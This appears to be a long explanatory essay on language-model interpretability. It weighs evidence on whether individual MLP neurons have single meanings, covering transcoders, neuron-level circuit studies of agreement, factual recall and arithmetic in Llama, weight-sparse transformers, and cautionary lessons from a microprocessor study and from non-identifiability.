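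Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers are imprecise. The share changes with depth, the cut-off for weak activations and what counts as "one thing". He estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations in small samples that he examined closely. He also describes an error in the other direction, in which a tool listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it used only earlier text, and so didn't show that the neuron often fired when "boat" came next. He says he included a single number because early readers felt lost without one.

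### How much can "one thing" cover?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-authored the sparse probing study, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

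The "iy" neuron shows how people can agree on what a neuron does and still disagree about what to call it. It fires for a pair of letters and for a phrase about home repairs. Cammarata counts it as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and how the neuron developed supports him. But an analyst who sees it fire still can't tell which meaning is present without looking at other neurons. Superposition would cause much the same problem for predicting what the model will do next.

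Cammarata replies that why things share a neuron matters more than where the boundary of "one thing" lies. If they share it because they are similar, an analyst can discover the similarity and use it to guess what else the neuron responds to. That isn't possible if they share it only because they rarely appear together. This is a fair reply to the complaint about definitions, but it makes the evidence for similarity more important, and similarity is easy to find after the fact. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw common patterns for random directions in BERT about as often as for real neurons. An audit of neurons would therefore be more informative if the same judge also assessed random directions. The "pr" neuron is more convincing than most examples partly because the things it responds to share an exact property that anyone can check.

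Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear meaning. Hindustan Times reports his worry that a partial account of a neuron can't guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. The same problem arises in any code in which combinations carry information, because knowing what each part means isn't enough to know what the combination means.

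Other critics thought the essay claimed more than its evidence supported. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. That estimate is compatible with a figure of 90% for readable poles, because knowing what most neurons respond to would still leave nearly all of their interactions unexplained.

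### The companion paper

On 10 November, Goodfire published a technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They group the ways a neuron comes to fire into "modes", according to which earlier units drive it. A neuron can have one mode or several. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes, perhaps because the two words share an ending. Grouping by cause improves on grouping by topic because it relies less on an analyst's judgement about what belongs together. They also include random directions as a baseline.

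They then test their descriptions in several ways, including predicting activations and writing new inputs that should make the neuron fire. They report a prediction accuracy of 95%, which is hard to interpret because it isn't clear what sample of tokens they used. As the earlier worked example showed, a description can score 95% on a balanced sample even if most of its predictions of firing are wrong on ordinary text.

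The claim about sparsity is easier to check. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, describes how Tigges and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, but did not change the one expert that always runs. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

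The post repeats the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, the share of neurons needed falls with size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number they need still rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

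The falling share of required neurons supports the idea that neurons in larger models are more specialised. To explain one particular answer, the number of required neurons matters more, because each one has to be understood. The required share in the largest Gemma 3 model is nearly three times the 7.8% from the mixture-of-experts model, so the 7.8% figure doesn't carry over to language models in general.

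### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of this dispute is about what makes neurons fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead looked at what neurons contribute to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks polysemantic, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Choi and colleagues' method had automatically generated a description of when the neuron fires, but that description doesn't mention the name.

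Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were still spread out, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

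The "John" neuron suggests that some disputes about meaning come from looking at only a neuron's inputs or only its outputs. It also fits neither theory neatly, because a password cracker and an apostle are unrelated topics, as superposition predicts, but they share a neuron for a good reason, which is that both are named John. The 1% is a narrower claim than it may seem. An MLP neuron always adds some multiple of the same output weights, so its output can have one meaning even when its inputs have several. A neuron that added "John" to text about both apostles and lemons would pass this test, but we would still need to explain why it responded to lemons.

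### Transcoders that rediscover neurons

The strongest evidence for neurons as units of computation comes from a tool that researchers designed to replace them. A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE, but instead of rebuilding a layer's activations it takes the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output y, using a much longer list of features f of which only a few may be active at once:

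f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), ŷ = W₂f + b₂

It is therefore a wider, sparser imitation of the MLP. Some versions keep only the k most active features instead of relying on ReLU. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. A neuron has the same two parts, so an analyst can compare features and neurons directly.

Gated neurons need one extra step, because they have two sets of input weights. Let g be the weighted sum that goes through the nonlinearity and u the other one. When g is large and positive, the nonlinearity hardly changes it, so the activation is roughly

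g × u = ¼ [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

The product is strongly positive when g + u is large and strongly negative when g is large and u is very negative. The effective input direction is therefore the sum of the two sets of weights for the positive pole and their difference for the negative pole.

Shabalin and Piotrowski made this comparison for 13 publicly available transcoders trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In most transcoders, these features formed a distinct cluster. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they made up 6% to 37% of the features, with larger shares in larger models. They accounted for 58% to 83% of all activations in those layers, because they fire much more often than the other features. They were rare in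 early layers.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. A neuron's activation also predicted very accurately when its matching feature would fire. But the feature fired on only about a third as many tokens as the neuron, so the transcoder had copied the neuron's strong responses and dropped many of the weak ones.

The researchers then trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with a different random seed for each member of the pair, and counted the features that appeared in both:

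| Features in the transcoder | Recur with another seed | Recur and match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Paulo and Belrose showed that most SAE features change with the seed. In these transcoder runs, about half or more of the stable features match a neuron. Making the transcoder about thirty times larger added only about 12,000 stable features, and the million-feature version had about as many stable features as the layer has neuron poles (20,480). These results suggest that a large share of the transcoder features that recur across seeds are the layer's neurons. Many of the remaining features had also hardly moved from their random starting points during training.

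Another test compares the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The transcoder's Jacobian agreed with the MLP's at only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, and all the other features together reached about 0.05. The other features help the transcoder predict the MLP's output, but they contribute little to reproducing how the MLP computes it.

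Neurons can also replace a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in an MLP and put the result back into the model. This worked badly until they trained one linear correction on the output. With the correction, it disturbed the model's predictions less than a transcoder did, although the transcoder came closer to the MLP's exact output. The correction is learned, so both methods in this comparison include trained components. The result fits with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which finds that neurons can support circuits as sparse as those built from SAE features.

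We should expect some of this whatever neurons mean, because the MLP applies its nonlinearity to one neuron at a time, so anything that imitates the MLP well will tend to copy its neurons. The copies are evidence that the network computes with neurons, but not that each neuron stands for one thing. The same study gives less support to that second claim. When Shabalin and Piotrowski used only the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features on an automatic test, but across the full range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. Cammarata would call many of those weaker responses related offshoots, but they were still harder to tell apart from other text on the automatic test.

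The study is also limited because it uses automatic measures of interpretability with no human raters, and because it concentrates on strong activations. With another common transcoder design, many features recurred across seeds without matching any neuron, and the researchers don't explain what those features are. They also found a case where learned features improved on neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it has no dedicated "red" neuron in the layer they examined and instead activates three neurons that each respond to other things as well. Some transcoder features in that layer combine two to four neurons and respond only to red.

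## Have findings about units led to working accounts of mechanisms?

Readable neurons are useful for mechanistic interpretability only if they help researchers work out how a network does something. Since late 2025, several studies of language models have combined measurements of neurons with causal experiments on specific behaviours. These studies differ in how much they explain and how much their explanations rely on the statistics.

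### Estimating a neuron's influence

When researchers look for a circuit, they usually start with gradient-based attribution, the quick estimate of every neuron's influence described earlier. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applied it to subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts came in pairs, such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". Let m be the score of "are" minus the score of "is", v the neuron's activation on the first prompt and v′ its activation on the second. The basic estimate is:

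attribution = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

If a neuron's activation is 3 for "parents" and 1 for "parent", and m rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the neuron contributes about 0.4 to the model's preference for "are".

To test a ranking, the researchers kept only the highest-ranked neurons, set all the others to their average values and measured m again:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m₀) / (m in the full model − m₀)

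m₀ is the value of m with every neuron set to its average. If the full model's m is 5, m₀ is 1 and the circuit alone gives 4.8, faithfulness is 0.95. This test measures whether the circuit is sufficient. To measure whether it is necessary, they removed the circuit and kept the rest, which should bring the same ratio down to 0. They selected neurons on 300 pairs for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 other pairs.

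In earlier comparisons of this kind, SAE features had produced much smaller circuits than neurons. Two changes closed the gap.

The first was to use the activations of the MLP's neurons as units, instead of the entries in its output. Earlier studies had treated each output entry as a neuron, but each entry is a sum over all the MLP's neurons and has no nonlinearity of its own to encourage it to have a distinct role. The change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Some of the evidence that neurons make poor units therefore came from experiments that had used output entries instead of neurons.

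The second change was a better attribution method. A gradient describes only the effect of a small change in an activation, so it can be misleading for a large one. The usual remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several points between v′ and v, but this is slow and can be noisy in deep networks. The researchers instead used RelP, which simplifies the network only while calculating the gradient, by treating three quantities as constants: the attention weights, the divisor that rescales each token's vector, and the factor by which the nonlinearity multiplies its input.

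Gated neurons need a correction because their activation is a product. Suppose the two weighted sums are g = 2 and u = 3, and the nonlinearity multiplies g by 0.9. The activation is 0.9 × 2 × 3 = 5.4. Multiplying each sum by its own gradient gives 5.4 for each, so the total is twice the real activation. RelP halves both gradients so that the contributions add up to the activation. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for Integrated Gradients in these experiments.

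With both changes, roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The researchers ran the tests on the original model, so the simplified gradients could affect which neurons they chose but not the test results for a given set of neurons.

### From a list of neurons to an explanation

To explain how the model uses these 200 neurons to choose a verb, the researchers examined the examples that activated each neuron most strongly and the neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues had generated for this family of models. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", they found middle-layer neurons that respond to plural nouns and are important at the word "secretaries". At "cars", where the model has to choose the verb, the important neurons were in late layers and mostly concerned the verb's form. This suggests that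 the model first records whether the subject is singular or plural and later uses that to select a verb.

The automatic descriptions were sometimes poor. They said that one of the highest-ranked neurons detected the Portuguese word "podem" at one pole and "direct references to objects or concepts" at the other. When the researchers read the examples, they concluded that the negative pole fires on plural subjects in English. A search of the descriptions for neurons about grammatical number would have missed this neuron, but the attribution score found it without using any description.

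The connections between the neurons are much harder to summarise. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The circuit contains only MLP neurons, so it doesn't explain how attention carries information about the subject past "near the cars".

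They got closer to a step-by-step account with the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used attribution to select 257 neurons in the chat version of the same model. Using the neurons' descriptions, they chose 23 and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4.

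For five of the six groups, intervening changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Such a specific error is good evidence that the group represents the identity of the state. Intervening on the "state" group had no such effect. Its descriptions were about as convincing as the others', so only the intervention showed that its name didn't describe its role.

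Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had already found the six categories in a different model in 2025, using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. Finding the same steps in another model with another method is encouraging, but the researchers knew the categories when they chose their 23 neurons, so the agreement is partly due to how they chose them.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that cross-layer transcoders can also be wrong, because they can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. That error would omit an intermediate step like "Texas" rather than add a false one, so it isn't a strong reason to doubt this result. The larger limitation is that 234 of the 257 neurons have no assigned role, and the researchers had excluded another 12 by hand.

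### Twenty-eight neurons that add

The most detailed account so far is of arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models represent months and weekdays in a circle, which suggested that the model might move six steps around the circle of months, like the hand of a clock.

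They first looked for where the model combines the month with the number. At each layer, they searched for a small set of directions that carried the month, using a method that learns the directions from swaps between prompts. For example, they took the activations along those directions from "six months after October" and put them into "two months after April". If the directions carry the month, the model should now answer "December", two months after October.

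These swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18, but the success rate for months was about 80 percentage points lower just after it. This suggests that the MLP had already used the month to compute something else. Separate searches on questions about weekdays, hours and ordinary sums pointed to the same layer.

The result of the computation was an ordinary number. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. When they copied it from "six months after August" into a sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The model therefore adds first and converts the sum into a month later. At the final token, the circle of months appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition, and was absent in layer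 18.

To find the neurons responsible, they calculated how much of each neuron's output weights lay along the directions that carry the answer:

ω = |R d| / |d|

Here d is the neuron's output weights and R projects them onto those directions. For random weights, ω would be about 0.06 with the 16 directions used for addition. Of the 14,336 neurons in the layer, 28 had a value above 0.4. Setting those 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting every other neuron in the layer to zero instead reduced it only to 86%.

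Feucht and colleagues then averaged each neuron's activation over all the prompts with the same sum. The resulting tuning curves were periodic. Some neurons repeated their response every time the sum rose by 2, and others every 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period also had output weights in the same plane, where the model represents the sum as an angle:

angle = 360° × sum / period

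For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. The model represents it in several planes at once:

| Period | Remainder of 22 | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 2 | 36° |

Each neuron's output weights form a fixed vector in its plane, and its activation sets the vector's length and can reverse its direction. The vectors from neurons with the same period add up to one that points at approximately the right angle, even if no single vector points to the answer.

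Short periods make the answer more precise, and long ones separate numbers such as 22 and 42. A period of 100 could in principle distinguish the numbers up to 100 by itself, but neighbouring sums would then differ by only 3.6°, compared with 180° for a period of 2. Feucht and colleagues tested this explanation by ablating the two neurons with a period of 2, and the model's probability shifted to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

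Gated neurons are well suited to adding angles, because they multiply two weighted sums. A standard identity gives the cosine of a sum in terms of products:

cos(α + β) = cos α × cos β − sin α × sin β

In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one weighted sum that depends on one number and another that depends on the other number. This fits the identity, though Feucht and colleagues only hypothesize that multiplication helps. In ordinary addition, both weighted sums depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons, so the simple version of the identity can't fully explain how they work there.

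This account needed the tuning curves, because the ablations alone would have shown only that 28 neurons matter for addition. But researchers who started from tuning curves would have had little reason to look at sums in layer 18, and a neuron that fires at both 6:00 and 16:00 could easily look polysemantic. The causal experiments showed them where to look and which variable to plot.

Even this account doesn't explain how attention brings the two numbers to the final token or how later layers turn 14 into "February". It is probably also missing some neurons with long periods, since most of the fall from 95% to 86% came from sums of two large numbers. Steering the model by changing only the angles required making the representation ten times its normal size, which suggests these features don't fully determine the answer. The experiments covered one model, and most of its prompts have nothing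 to do with addition.

### Searching for groups without choosing a task

Feucht and colleagues knew they were looking for arithmetic. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons in the same model without choosing the behaviours in advance. They used about ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

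For each prompt, they estimated how much every neuron influenced the model's most likely next token:

a = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt and p is the probability of that token. The formula uses the whole activation instead of a difference because there is no second prompt to compare with. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers and left out the last two layers, where influence was less concentrated.

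To check the score, they applied it to arithmetic prompts and compared its top 40 neurons in layer 18 with those Feucht and colleagues had already found. The score recovered 17 of the 28 neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays, while 40 neurons chosen at random would include almost none. It still missed 11 known addition neurons.

The next step was to count how often two neurons were in the top five of their layers on the same prompt. The raw count is misleading, because two neurons that are often influential will share many prompts by chance. The researchers therefore used a z-score, which in its simplest form is:

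z = (shared prompts − number expected by chance) / standard deviation expected by chance

Shilov and colleagues linked two neurons if both were influential on at least five of the same prompts and the z-score of that overlap was at least 8. Suppose two neurons are each influential on 100,000 of ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would share about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 31, so they would need to share about 1,250 to reach a z-score of 8. Two neurons that are each influential on only 1,000 prompts would share 0.1 on average if unrelated, so sharing five would already give a z-score of about 15.

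This produced a graph of neurons, which they divided into groups, or communities, with the Leiden algorithm. It looks for the division with the highest value of:

total over communities of (z-scores of links inside − γ × number of pairs inside)

A community of six neurons has 15 pairs, so with γ = 256 the z-scores of its links must add up to more than 3,840 for it to raise the total. A higher γ therefore produces smaller, more tightly linked communities. No single value of γ suited every behaviour, so they ran the algorithm with six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which were among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.

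So far, these are only statistics. To test each community, they used about ten million further prompts and measured the change in the model's prediction with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original probability of each possible next token and q is its probability after the intervention, then:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

It is 0 if nothing changes. If the model had been certain of one word, a KL divergence of 0.7 would mean that the word's probability had fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 would mean that it had fallen to about 82%. A community had to pass three tests within the same set of layers:

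- Necessity: setting the community to zero must change the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: setting every MLP neuron in those layers to zero, except the community and the always-on neurons, must change it by at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: setting the community to zero as well, so that only the always-on neurons remain, must change it by at least 0.7.

Without the third test, any community could appear sufficient in layers that didn't matter for the prompt.

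### Six neurons for "an"

English uses "an" before "essential" but "a" before "crucial". The model's most likely next word after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", with a probability of 75%. When Shilov and colleagues removed one community, the most likely next word became "crucial". That community had passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an".

That figure shows that the community is specific to "an", but not that it matters on most prompts that end in "an". To check this, the researchers sampled 8,000 such prompts without regard to whether the community had passed. They tested its six neurons in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14:

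| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove every MLP neuron except four always-on ones | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 |

The six layers have 86,016 MLP neurons, so on a typical prompt these ten accounted for nearly all of the neurons' effect on the next-word prediction. On average, removing the six neurons changed the probability of the model's original top word by 0.42, and keeping only the ten changed it by 0.08. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect, but this is a weak control, as it was for the part-of-speech neurons.

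Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in the six layers. This may be because some of the other neurons promote words that don't fit "an" and the six neurons normally outweigh them, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

The community is also highly redundant. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of the six neurons on 100 prompts, switching off all other neurons in those layers except the always-on ones. The average KL divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any five, and 4.56 with none. It was 0.68 with the strongest neuron alone and 0.07 when one other neuron was added.

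Ablating neurons one at a time would have missed all six in this setting. The co-occurrence statistic was useful for picking a group to test together, but it couldn't show that the group was redundant. Other communities work differently. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

These experiments don't establish a full mechanism. They show that the six neurons together make the next word fit "an", but they don't show what each neuron responds to or whether the early ones drive the later ones. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some communities may be real circuits with successive steps, while others may just push repeatedly in the same direction.

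### What it means to explain 10.3% of prompts

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. The requirement for this figure is modest, because a prompt counts as "explained" if a community accounts for what the MLP neurons do in a single layer at the final token. All other layers run normally, and so does attention. The share falls as the requirement gets stricter:

| A single community accounts for | Prompts |
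|---|---|
| At least 1 layer | 10.3% |
| At least 4 layers | 8.7% |
| At least 12 layers | 3.3% |

The model has 32 layers, so even the last row leaves most layers unexplained. The remaining prompts may depend on larger groups of neurons, or the method may have missed the right ones. The method can't find groups that work across several token positions, and a neuron can belong to only one community in each run of the algorithm.

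With thousands of communities and many sets of layers to try, some will pass by luck. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller experiment with one million prompts. They shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, which kept the size of every community and how often each neuron appeared. They also repeated the whole search with other ways of choosing the influential neurons:

| How the search ranked neurons | Prompts explained |
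|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Activation relative to the neuron's usual level | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

About three of the ten percentage points therefore don't depend on finding the right groups. The other seven are good evidence that neurons that are repeatedly influential together often work together.

The searches that used only activations did slightly worse than the shuffled communities. Finding the neurons that fired most strongly on the same prompts did not help identify the groups that control the prediction, even after the researchers adjusted for each neuron's usual level of activity. Co-occurrence became informative only when they counted each neuron's influence, measured with gradients, which already estimate the effect of an intervention. This is firmer evidence for the earlier suspicion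 that activation statistics are a poor way to choose which neurons to study, though they may still help to describe a neuron.

Most of the behaviours are also simple. A language model classified the communities found at γ = 256. Those that complete common phrases, such as "each other", covered 31% of the prompts explained at that setting, and those that suppress a particular token covered 20%. Those that perform retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, copying and factual recall, covered 2.9% of the explained prompts, or less than 0.2% of all the prompts tested. The researchers warn that the labels may be inaccurate, but the communities probably leave unexplained most of what people want to understand about a language model.

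### Training a network to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest, which were most of the weights, to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

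They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm learned which units it could fix at their average values while keeping the error low. The units were neurons, single channels of attention heads, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to a token's list of numbers. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar overall performance.

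The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP fires for either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The model then produces the matching mark. Unlike the account of "an", this one covers each part's input, its computation and where its output goes.

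A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head applies a threshold to that average to detect a list inside another list. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted two failures. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause the model to close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it with only one. Both failures occurred in the full model. The second also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

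These predictions are stronger evidence than a good score on the original task because they concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit. Statistics had a supporting role. The pruning algorithm chose the units, and the researchers used activations to name them and further interventions to test the names.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and they don't expect the method to produce leading models. They closely examined three circuits, which they had chosen for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a working day on each. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between them. Changing the "quote type" signal in a sparse model then changed the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark, but they describe this work as preliminary.

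Ordinary networks may not have parts as simple as those in weight-sparse networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, and that this isn't true of ordinary models. According to a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the main advantage of sparse weights is certainty that the units interact through only a few connections. Analysts of an ordinary model don't have that certainty, even if its neurons are easy to interpret.

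### When a small circuit is the wrong one

Small circuits can also be misleading, even in sparse models. A 2026 forum post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. It then tested a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The pruning algorithm found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten units for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she". The model had never learned the nonsense task, so the algorithm must have built the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

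Pruning even changed what some units represented. In the full model, one unit was positive for men's names, but in a pruned circuit it was negative for women's names and close to zero otherwise. A description based on the unit's activations in the pruned circuit would therefore be wrong for the full model.

In another test, the algorithm searched 100 times for a circuit that chose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The two people had opposite genders in every sentence it used. Many of the circuits did well on these sentences but failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, as they would if they picked the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on the same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut.

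The post set removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Its author thinks averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. The successful predictions about brackets also make it unlikely that Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit was an artifact of the algorithm.

A commenter on the post suspects that recent work on neurons has a similar problem, but hadn't checked. When an experimenter removes thousands of neurons at once, their effects can cancel out, and a small remaining group can look sufficient only because of that cancellation. The studies of Llama are less exposed to this than a pruning algorithm that searches directly for a good score. Feucht and colleagues chose their 28 neurons by their output weights and found that they also mattered for questions with new wording, and Shilov and colleagues ran the same tests on shuffled communities.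 But both studies tested sufficiency by removing all the other neurons in the chosen layers together, apart from any always-on ones. The commenter recommends removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets instead. If the six "an" neurons really are sufficient, the model should still produce a word that fits, whichever of the other neurons are missing.

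## Can sound statistics still support a wrong mechanism?

The misleading circuits above came from networks that nobody fully understands, so exposing them took further experiments. A method is easier to judge on a machine that engineers already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to an old computer chip and compared the results with its known design.

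### Donkey Kong transistors

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier project had photographed its circuitry under a microscope and built a simulator that computes the voltage on every wire and the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulator.

Engineers explain the chip's operation as a repeating cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The adder that does this is built from logic gates, and the gates are built from transistors. A good analysis of the transistors should recover at least part of this explanation.

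In the first experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the system could still draw a game's first frame. Forcing on any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped exactly one. The rest made no difference. It would be naive to conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors".

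The measurement is largely sound. The simulator is deterministic and the experiment covered every transistor, so repeating it would give the same list. But the transistors on the list belong to general-purpose parts such as adders. Suppose one of them matters only when an addition produces a carry in a certain position, and only Donkey Kong performs such an addition while starting up. Breaking that transistor would stop only Donkey Kong, even though its function is not specific to that game.

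The tuning curves didn't help either. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor had recently switched on and plotted this against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, much like cells in the visual cortex, but none of the five they show is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the curves reflect differences between stages of the game.

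They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip computes.

Full access to an artificial network's internals isn't enough to prevent this problem, though people often cite it as an advantage over studying brains. Jonas and Kording also had the chip's complete wiring and could record every state.

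A better reply is that researchers can use this access to design more informative experiments. Jonas and Kording ran games on the chip without controlling which instructions it executed. They write that the lesions would have meant much more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and that someone who knew about adders could have searched for one. Feucht and colleagues did something similar in Llama, locating the layer that adds before they plotted any tuning curves. Their curves were the same kind of statistic as the chip's, but they had causal evidence that the sum was the right variable to plot.

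Transistors are also less promising units to analyze than neurons. The chip has only one type of transistor, with three terminals, so what a transistor does depends almost entirely on the parts around it. An MLP neuron can have thousands of learned input weights, which lets it detect something fairly specific on its own. Single-neuron analysis may therefore still work even though single-transistor analysis failed. But that failure suggests that some computations will make sense only at the level of groups, as addition does on the chip.

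### Many explanations for one network

Even with the right kind of experiment, several mechanisms may fit the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns about this problem, called non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could exhaustively search large sets of possible explanations.

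Their main example was XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A simple made-up network shows how two explanations of XOR can fit equally well. If the inputs are x and y:

neuron 1 = ReLU(x + y)

neuron 2 = ReLU(x + y − 0.5)

output = 3 × neuron 1 − 4 × neuron 2

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
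| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

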